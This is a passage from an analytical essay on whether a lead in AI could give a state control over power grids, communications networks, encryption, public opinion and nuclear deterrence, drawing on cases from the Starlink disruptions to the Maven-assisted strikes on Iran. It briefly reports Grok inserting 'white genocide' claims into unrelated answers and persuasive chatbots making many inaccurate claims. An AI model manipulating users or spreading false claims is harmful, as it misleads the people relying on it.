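Control through dependence is more plausible and easier to test. An operator could run a simulated grid with the best foreign model, an open-weight model and conventional software. The foreign supplier would have little power if the alternatives made the grid only slightly more expensive to run, but a great deal if they led to frequent blackouts. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was not a real test, because no grid had had time to become dependent on the model.

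Contracts would provide earlier evidence. A utility that hires a foreign company to forecast demand can ignore the forecast. It gives up much more control if the company's AI sends commands directly to power stations, runs on servers abroad, and has replaced the staff who knew how to do the work. Regular drills without the AI would show whether the utility could still manage. If it couldn't, the supplier's government would hold a chokepoint.

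## Communication: networks, secrecy and what people are told

Control of communication can mean control of the networks that carry messages, the codes that keep messages secret, or the information people receive. A lead in AI helps much more with some of these than with others. The owners of today's networks got their power mostly by laying cables and launching satellites. The best AI models have already found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. AI can also change people's opinions, but only if they use it, and a better model gives little extra influence.

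### Cables and cloud services

Early on 5 August 1914, hours after Britain declared war on Germany, the crew of the British ship Alert hauled up German telegraph cables from the bed of the English Channel and cut them. British companies owned more than half of the world's undersea cables, and Britain had most of the ships that could lay and repair them. A month later, a German cruiser cut a British cable at Fanning Island in the Pacific, but British messages could take another route.

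Germany then had to send many messages by radio, which anyone could pick up, or over the cables of neutral countries. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used an American diplomatic line that passed through London to propose an alliance with Mexico against the United States. British codebreakers intercepted and read the telegram. Its publication in March helped bring the United States into the war a month later.

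Britain's control began with a technological lead. British companies were the first to make and lay long undersea cables successfully, but they needed about half a century to turn that lead into a network that others could not match.

Undersea cables still carry nearly all the data sent between continents, and anyone with a ship can damage one. In November 2024 two cables in the Baltic Sea failed within about a day, and investigators suspected a Chinese cargo ship of dragging its anchor across them. Finland stayed online through other cables, and a repair crew restored its link to Germany in ten days.

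Cloud companies can be more precise and cut off a single customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other office software at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union put Nayara under sanctions. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the service about a week later. Microsoft had this power because it hosted the software, and the power did not depend on AI.

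AI could make this dependence harder to escape. As Cruzes explains, a company can postpone the analysis of stored data or move it to another region, but a model that answers people's questions has to run fairly close to them to respond quickly. A country that lost its local cloud provider might therefore struggle to replace it with chips on another continent.

A state with better AI might also break into networks it does not own, though Chinese hackers have done this without an AI lead. In 2024 American officials disclosed that a group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several large American telephone companies.

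### Starlink in Ukraine and Iran

Starlink, a service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, uses thousands of satellites in low orbit to connect small terminals on the ground to the internet. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian armed forces used. Starlink terminals began arriving within days, and the army came to depend on them.

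That dependence gave Musk a say in the war. In September 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In February 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine by blocking terminals that Russian troops were using without permission.

By October 2026 Ukrainian drone units also relied on Starshield, a military version of the service. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that new restrictions suddenly limited how fast a terminal could move without losing its connection. Troops had to cancel combat missions. In AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (2026), the commander of one drone regiment says his unit lost drones because their communications failed.

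Some units were back to normal within days, but the defence ministry did not report full speeds until 24 October, after President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had appealed to Washington. Ukraine could not lift the restrictions itself. Nobody accepted responsibility for the slowdown. According to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink satellite access is fully back after weeklong disruption* (2026), Trump denied that his government had ordered it, while Musk wrote that the US government owns Starshield and that the military and "ultimately POTUS" decide any limits.

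An opponent can interfere with a network it does not control. When Iran shut down its internet during protests in January 2026, some people got online with smuggled Starlink terminals, and the authorities jammed the signals. The jamming cut off many users, but it did not let Iran run the network or read its traffic.

### SpaceX's rockets, satellites and AI

SpaceX owns rockets, satellites and an AI developer, xAI, which it bought in February 2026. Huxiu's *SpaceX的另一面* (2026), a Chinese business article, cites US aviation regulators' figures showing that the company carried out 161 of the 195 launches they licensed in the 2025 financial year. It also reports that Musk holds 82.3 per cent of the shareholder votes, so other investors can do little to overrule him.

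The launches may be the hardest part for a competitor to copy. Glenn Canales, a satellite industry analyst, argues that a shortage of rockets now holds back every satellite network more than a shortage of money or radio frequencies does. In *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative* (2026), he writes that other operators' schedules depend on SpaceX's tests of its new rocket, Starship. Even Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, has paid SpaceX to launch some of its satellites.

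SpaceX built this position before it owned an AI developer, and has since used that position to pay for AI. According to Huxiu, the company's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was about $28.5 billion, of which 82 per cent went on computing power for AI. *Starlink Growth Slows as AI Takes the Lead at SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the AI business had overtaken Starlink in the company's results by the third quarter.

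Combining the businesses could still give SpaceX new kinds of influence. *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* (Lange, 2026) describes how SpaceX rents computing power to Google and Anthropic, whose models compete with its own chatbot, Grok. This could give SpaceX leverage over them, but it also needs their money, and they can build their own data centres. A government that relied on SpaceX for satellites might also hesitate to restrict Grok.

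### What AI has found in encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but seem impractical to solve. One widely used system, RSA, depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product alone. A large enough quantum computer could solve such problems, but nobody has built one yet. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. The main ones use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

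On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published lattice results that one of its internal models had found. The most prominent was a new quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the kind used in NIST's main standards. Other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give an attacker less to exploit.

A panel of cryptographers had received the work two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that breaking the actual standards with the new attack would take vastly more computation than with older attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The result matters because it suggests that enlarging structured lattices in a certain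 way adds less security than experts had believed. The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether this will make the standards any easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption while developing alternatives based on other mathematics.

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

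On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting encryption already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately.

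Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

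Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this leaves everyone else relying on rumours. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the discoveries affect both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, the other main system on today's web. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Without more detail, outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses would let someone read messages cheaply or only make a very expensive attack slightly cheaper.

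### Why codebreakers keep quiet

People who learn that others can read their messages will change their code. In May 1927, British ministers read intercepted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government switched to a system that British codebreakers could not read, and Britain lost one of its best sources. Britain had been more careful ten years earlier with the Zimmermann telegram, when its agents got a second copy from a telegraph office in Mexico City so that Germany would think the leak had happened there.

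The first government to break a cipher gains most by keeping the break secret and using what it learns sparingly, because publishing it would give rivals the same knowledge and prompt its targets to switch ciphers. Switching would not protect messages that someone has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later.

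Publishing the method before people have replaced their encryption would also help criminals, so the companies have a good reason to withhold it for now. The agencies' public warning has already removed part of the advantage any codebreaker would get from staying silent, because potential targets everywhere can start switching. But switching takes time: an executive order from June 2026 gives American agencies until 2030 to start using post-quantum methods to set up encryption keys on their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish the whole switch.

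These dates suggest that a lead in codebreaking could be valuable but short-lived. If Chinese developers are still roughly four to eight months behind, they may find the same weaknesses long before most organisations have switched. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, so others are likely to find them too. However, the lag in codebreaking may differ from the general lag, and a government could gain a great deal of intelligence in a few months.

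The US government seems to want to keep that advantage. The NSA is considering a rule that would give it the first look at important codebreaking results from AI companies, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The rule might also require security clearances for sensitive work. The sources said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already paused their cryptography research at the agency's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to make such decisions.

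Critics expect the policy to hold back American researchers more than foreign ones. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. One of the anonymous sources said Anthropic had already lost almost two months to the pause. A pause helps if it keeps a dangerous method from leaking while people replace their encryption, but it also prevents the companies from finding other weaknesses and warning the public about them.

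A government can also gain access to secrets by controlling a supplier of encryption equipment, without solving any hard mathematics. From 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. They had the company weaken some of the machines, then read the customers' messages. This gave them access for decades, far longer than any AI developer has kept its lead.

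### How well AI persuades people

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs include control over what people know and believe among the ways AI could concentrate power. They mention censorship and disinformation, but also the possibility that a few people have much better AI analysis than everyone else.

The largest experiments have studied persuasion by chatbots. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

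The chatbots moved opinions by about 9 points on average. A version that combined the most persuasive methods moved them by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. The chatbots were most persuasive when their answers contained many factual claims, but about 30 per cent of the claims made by the most persuasive version were inaccurate.

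A more advanced model gave only a small advantage. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. By that estimate, even America's full advantage over China in AI compute, which is roughly sevenfold, would add less than 1.5 points. Training specifically for persuasion mattered more, and with it a small open-weight model could match a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Using information about each person to tailor the arguments had very little effect.

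Chatbots changed opinions about real candidates less in the United States than in Canada or Poland. *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 people, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

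Participants in these studies had agreed to talk to a chatbot, usually for money, and nobody argued the other side. A real campaign has to find voters willing to spend several minutes being persuaded. Chen and colleagues (2025) took this into account and estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaigning, but they also found that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. The experiments measured stated opinions, not votes, so they don't show how much a chatbot could change an election.

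### Governments and what models say

A popular assistant might have more influence than a campaign chatbot, because people go to it with their own questions. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The researchers Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. The Chinese models refused to answer far more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. In 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. CAISI has an interest in making Chinese products look bad, but its result agrees with the academic research.

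The US government has mainly used its power as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order does not apply to models sold to the public, but a developer might find it easier to make one model for both markets.

The owners of AI systems can also influence what people are told. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. Whoever made the change needed only access to those instructions, not a better model than anyone else had.

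A government can influence models it doesn't own by putting large amounts of material online that developers then use for training. Hannah Waight and colleagues found text from Chinese state media in a widely used training dataset, and showed that training an open model on such text made its answers more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers when people asked about China in Chinese than in English.

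Evidence about similar Russian efforts is mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a Russian network, 33 per cent of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later found such claims in only 5 per cent of answers, mostly on subjects that better sources had not covered. NewsGuard had asked about false stories it already knew the network was spreading, so its figure is probably a poor guide to ordinary use.

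### Whether competing models are enough

Some people doubt that AI will give anyone control over opinion, since users can consult another model, a newspaper or a friend. A political party facing a persuasive chatbot can also build its own. Open weights make censorship easier to undo. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

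The argument that competition between models protects people from slanted information is strong where people have a choice and use it. It is much weaker in China, where the government blocks foreign services and the leading American developers don't offer theirs. The government's control comes from its power over the market, which it would have even if Chinese models were second-rate. In poorer countries, people may use whichever assistant is free or already on their phone. Competition also helps less if many models learned from the same slanted sources.

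### How to tell whether AI is the cause

The best evidence that an AI lead gives control of networks would be a country or company using AI to build a competitive satellite network in a few years without SpaceX's advantage in rockets. If China completed its own large networks while still behind in AI, that would suggest factories and launches matter more than an AI lead. A hack would be strong evidence only if the attacker could keep running the network while its engineers resisted, as with a power grid.

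Codebreaking is harder to judge, because a government that could read its rivals' messages would try to hide it. Once most systems have switched to new encryption, Anthropic and OpenAI could safely publish when they found weaknesses in the old encryption and what an attack would have cost. Researchers could then check how much later weaker models were able to find them. A gap of several years would have given the leader a much larger advantage than a gap of a few months, because it could have read other countries' secrets for longer.

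To measure control over opinion, researchers would have to follow people for months while they used several assistants and their usual sources of news. Control would come from AI capability if the best model still changed people's opinions much more than a cheap one did, but it would belong to a phone company if opinions changed just as much whenever the company switched its default assistant.

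## Defence: could an AI lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

Rivals' nuclear weapons could prevent a country with a lead in AI from gaining military dominance. North Korea's arsenal already limits what much richer opponents can make it do. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a country with far better AI would face the same limit unless its AI could stop rivals from retaliating.

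### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. It depends on how many weapons would survive, so a country with a few hundred well-hidden warheads may be safer than one with thousands in places its enemy can hit. If two countries both have this capability, attacking first would be suicidal for either.

Governments protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can leave their garrisons and hide in a crisis.

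Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways an attacker could take this capability away. It could destroy every weapon before launch, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could cut the links between a country's leaders and the people who launch its weapons. Or it could shoot down the missiles its rival fired back. An attacker would probably combine these methods, since good missile defences could stop the few weapons that a first strike missed.

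### The requirements of a disarming strike

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes one of the most detailed cases that AI could allow such an attack. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker would have to do at the same time:

1. Prevent "launch on warning", in which a country fires its missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack.
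2. Find all the submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and destroy them within minutes.
3. Find and destroy the missile launchers that move by road.
4. Destroy every missile silo, which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, meaning leaders' moral and political reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale argues that these have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s. In his longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he considers a surprise attack in peacetime the easiest kind, because mobile launchers would be in their garrisons, bombers at their bases, and only a few submarines at sea.

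He thinks the attacker could prevent launch on warning with very little help from AI. Submarines close to the coast could fire missiles on low, fast paths that reach inland targets within about ten minutes. He estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

### The price of an interceptor

Pimpale's main argument is about the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends on weapons. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country defending itself would run out of money long before its rival did. But if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival, without comparable AI, still paid $1 million for a missile, defence would become cheaper than attack.

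Suppose the rival responds by building 1,000 more missiles for $1 billion:

| Price of an interceptor | Cost of 1,000 interceptors | Cost per dollar the rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 billion | $10.00 |
| $1 million | $1 billion | $1.00 |
| $100,000 | $100 million | $0.10 |

The bottom row needs a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by an order of magnitude, or ten times, which would only bring the two sides level. (His longer essay does mention "orders of magnitude".)

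His evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, sales and administration 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching the rockets 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold fall would require production to become much cheaper too.

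Some parts could become far cheaper than that. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing costs, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. An order for tens of thousands of interceptors would spread these costs over many more units, even without AI.

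The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough to stop one missile. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, the defender must fire six to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping one missile. At $100,000 each, six interceptors cost $600,000, which is still less than the missile costs.

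But a missile can release decoys. If it released ten that the defence could not tell from the real warhead, the defence would have to stop 11 objects. That would take 66 interceptors costing $6.6 million, making the missile the cheaper weapon again. AI might learn to recognise decoys, but rivals would try to hide how their decoys behaved in tests, or make them behave misleadingly.

Interceptors already in orbit might avoid this problem by hitting a missile soon after launch, before it releases anything. Pimpale suggests about 100,000 of them, which would cost $10 billion at his low price and $1 trillion at his high one. But the rival would see them going into orbit and could prepare weapons that don't fly through space. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles to a coastal city.

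### Whether AI could find submarines

Nuclear weapons on submarines are the hardest to find. Pimpale proposes searching for the submarines with many satellites. Some would use radar to spot the faint wake that a moving submarine can leave on the surface. Others would use lasers, which he thinks could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. He estimates that an attacker could find most submarines within two to four years if AI sped up the design and production of this equipment enough.

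The United States has tracked a rival's submarines before. During the Cold War, Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, and the American navy laid underwater microphones there to detect them. The Soviets later kept their submarines closer to home, but the Americans still tracked many of them. Pimpale quotes an American admiral who said that in the mid-1980s "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Pimpale thinks the United States has since lost this ability.

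The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster, so that by 2040 it has made a century of progress in a decade. The United States is building 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for decades. Before the last one's first patrol, sensing technology would have reached a level that planners expected only fifty years after that submarine retired.

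Pruet and colleagues present this as a scenario to prepare for and do not estimate its likelihood. It shows how badly a sudden acceleration in research could undermine a long-lived weapon, but not that a century of ordinary progress would make submarines visible. That depends on whether a quiet submarine leaves any trace that a sensor could detect from far away.

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles and is getting noisier as shipping increases. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided underwater. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies most often expected to reveal submarines and found that only one, the use of AI to analyse sound from underwater microphones, would improve detection. Sanchez describes this improvement as "evolutionary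 rather than revolutionary" and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Other research mostly agrees. Stefanick (2025) concludes that hunting American missile submarines would take enormous spending with a highly uncertain result. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that, in most of the areas it studied, warming seas are shortening the distance at which submarines can be detected by sound. But in *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian group (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues) warned that the task of keeping submarines hidden might become "insuperable".

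The difficulty of the search also depends on where the submarines patrol. American missile submarines roam the deep ocean, so a Chinese attacker would have to search nearly all of it. Russia and China keep theirs near their own coasts. An American attacker would know roughly where to look, but enemy ships and aircraft would try to stop the search.

Pimpale accepts that new technology may help both sides, but argues that a large AI lead would help one side much more. He expects a new submarine to take at least five years to build even with very advanced AI, longer than he estimates for the sensors. But the hider could also use decoys, such as underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones could change the sounds they make to sound like a submarine. A country could build hundreds of these decoys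 much sooner than a new submarine.

### Why a good chance of success is not enough

A single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival had six at sea and an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one survived to fire. Likewise, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 land-based missiles would have only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all.

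These calculations treat every failure as independent, but one unexpected trick could make many attacks fail together. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. A navy can practise following submarines, but not destroying all of a rival's weapons at once. Testing malware on a rival's nuclear command network might look like the start of a war. An attacker could test it on a copy, but the copy would include only what the attacker's spies had learned.

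Cutting off a country's leaders from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if an attack seems to have destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that someone could still order a launch if Moscow was destroyed.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy its enemy's entire nuclear arsenal. Many academics think it does, since even a surviving tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal could devastate the United States. American governments have long pursued "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If those governments are right, AI that enabled a strike well short of perfect could still make American threats more believable. But a president would have to accept losing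 one or two cities, with only an untested estimate that the losses would be that small.

More accurate weapons might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. With accurate enough missiles, an attacker could use much smaller nuclear warheads. Pimpale estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But a president would still have to order hundreds of nuclear explosions in a country that had not attacked. American leaders declined to do anything like this when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

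### What faster progress would change

AI seems most likely to help an attacker by finding mobile launchers. Satellites already collect more pictures than people can study, and AI could search them for trucks of the right size and shape. It could also make missiles more accurate, or find flaws in the software that warns of an attack. It could probably make missile defence cheaper, but perhaps not by enough to beat large numbers of decoys. Finding every submarine seems the hardest of these tasks.

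Some of the replies to Pimpale depend on AI advancing gradually, so that a country with mobile launchers has time to hide them under netting, build dummies, and drive the real ones faster and more often. These measures don't require good AI, but they do take time, and a rival's breakthrough might come without warning. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that a dangerous gap could open if one country's AI improved faster than others could adapt. They worry most about better analysis of data that a country already collects, because its rivals would see no new satellites or sensors.

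Better software can find a submarine in old recordings only if a sensor picked up some trace of it. An attacker that needed more sensors would have to build and launch them, and its rivals could see that happening. A sudden software breakthrough therefore threatens launchers that satellites already photograph more than it threatens submarines in the deep ocean. Sanchez's forecast for the coming decades might also fail if AI did several decades of research in a few years.

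Other counterarguments would hold even if AI advanced very quickly. The attacker could not rehearse the strike, and its own experts might not know whether a rival had found a way to fool their AI. A bunker 700 metres underground might survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew its exact location. Better AI might reduce a leader's doubts by simulating the attack, but the simulation could not account for a rival's secrets that the attacker had not discovered.

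Pimpale has therefore shown that a country far enough ahead in AI might one day threaten its rivals' nuclear weapons, and that cost is worth tracking, but not that any country is close to doing so. He estimates the current lead over China at seven months, which looks far too short for a project that would take two to five years even after AI became good enough.

### Winning below the nuclear level

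A country could leave its rivals' nuclear weapons alone and still use AI to win smaller wars, or wars against countries with no such weapons. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even this would be easy against a major power. (Weisiger is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, whose Perry World House published the paper.)

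One reason is that enemies learn to be unpredictable. Nobody, however clever, can reliably beat an opponent who plays rock, paper, scissors at random. In 1940, German generals defeated France by sending their tanks through the Ardennes forest while French and British troops moved into Belgium. If the Allies had noticed sooner, they might have surrounded the attackers. A superintelligent general could have chosen the best plan available and still have risked defeat.

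Modern weapons also make it dangerous to gather troops, so both sides spread out and dig in. Excellent AI might find the way to break through such defences with the fewest losses, but the attacker could still lose a great many soldiers and machines.

AI would also let an army act faster, for example by directing swarms of drones. Opponents would probably respond as both sides have in Ukraine, where they put up nets and jammed radio signals as drones became more important. Any machine that works well becomes a target, so an army has to replace its losses constantly. How quickly it can manufacture replacements may then matter more than the speed of its AI.

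Weisiger does expect AI to make a large difference against a country whose army is already outdated. The limits he describes are also weaker if AI can build factories as well as direct battles, as in Davidson's account of one country outgrowing the rest. He assumes that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, which Pimpale disputes.

### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the American forces relied heavily on AI. Their main targeting software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield. It also identified which American unit was best placed to hit a target and suggested which weapons to use. Semafor's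 *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven cut hours or days of planning to minutes.

The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the number of targets had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

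On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. Bloomberg found that at least 123 of the dead were children. The school was on a site that American forces believed to be a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By March, a preliminary military investigation had reportedly found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

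AI's role is still in dispute. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, but a reviewer working from old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. In September, Bloomberg described the findings of an unpublished Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, which gives a wider range of causes than the headline suggests, including old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

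Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The retired American general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its findings by then, more than three months after members of Congress demanded them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

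All of these accounts could be true. Software that searches a database quickly also passes on the database's mistakes quickly, and a busy officer may approve the result without looking for newer evidence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school. Some targeting experts think more AI could prevent such errors, for instance by checking each target against public maps. The evidence so far supports blaming the targeting process as a whole, but it does not show that the school would have been spared if people had done all the work.

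The war is clearer evidence that hitting targets quickly does not guarantee success. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers used the Strait of Hormuz because of the danger. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven could help officers choose the next target, but could not predict whether destroying that target would make Iran's government give in.

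Iran's resistance is also a reason to doubt that AI could disarm a nuclear power. A 2006 study that Pimpale cites counted 799 places in Russia that an American first strike would have to hit. American and Israeli forces hit more targets than that in Iran in the first 24 hours, but Iran could still fire back afterwards. An attack on Russia would have to destroy the most dangerous targets within minutes. The comparison is imperfect, because the attackers did not use nuclear weapons and Iran could retaliate with cheap conventional ones.

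Camouflage may be one reason why fast targeting achieves less than expected. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since then, but crews hiding nuclear launchers from an attacker would choose dark or cloudy nights to move them.

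### How a country could test these claims

The best test of whether submarines can still hide would be to try to track them, and a navy could start with its own. A separate team would try to follow all the navy's missile submarines for several months while their crews used decoys and tried to escape. Finding one submarine for a few hours would prove little. If the team always knew where every submarine was, even in the deep ocean, the case for Pimpale's view would be much stronger. If it kept losing them, an attacker could hardly expect to do better against a rival's submarines.

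Missile defence would need a similar test against many missiles at once, with decoys the defenders had never seen. The price of each interceptor in government contracts would show whether AI was changing the cost-exchange ratio. Outsiders could also count radar satellites and interceptors in orbit, because a country could not easily hide tens of thousands of them.

A navy that could track its rival's submarines would want to keep that secret, as would a government that had broken a code. The public might therefore learn about a failed test of missile defence long before it learned about a successful test of submarine tracking.

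## Stopping a rival by sabotage or preventive war

A country that thinks a rival's AI could one day disarm it has a reason to act before then. Preventive action means using sabotage or force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas pre-emption means striking an enemy who seems about to attack. A country behind in AI might take preventive action to stop the leader from pulling away. The leader might also act while it can still beat its rivals, to stop them from catching up. Withholding chips has a similar purpose, but an attack on a rival's data centres could start a war.

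### The commitment problem

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would usually do better to settle without fighting. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) why they may fail to settle when one side is getting stronger. The rising country can promise not to demand more later, but nobody could make it keep the promise once it was strong. The declining country knows this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

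In a simple version, two countries dispute a prize worth 1. The declining country's chance of winning a war is p now and p′ later, and war costs it c. It gives the future a weight of d and the present a weight of 1 − d. Fighting now is worth p − c on average. If it waits, the most its rival can offer today is the whole prize, which is worth 1 − d. After that, the rival needs to concede only what the declining country could get by fighting later, p′ − c. The declining country therefore fights now if

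p − c > (1 − d) + d(p′ − c)

Take p = 0.5, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9:

| Chance of winning later (p′) | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
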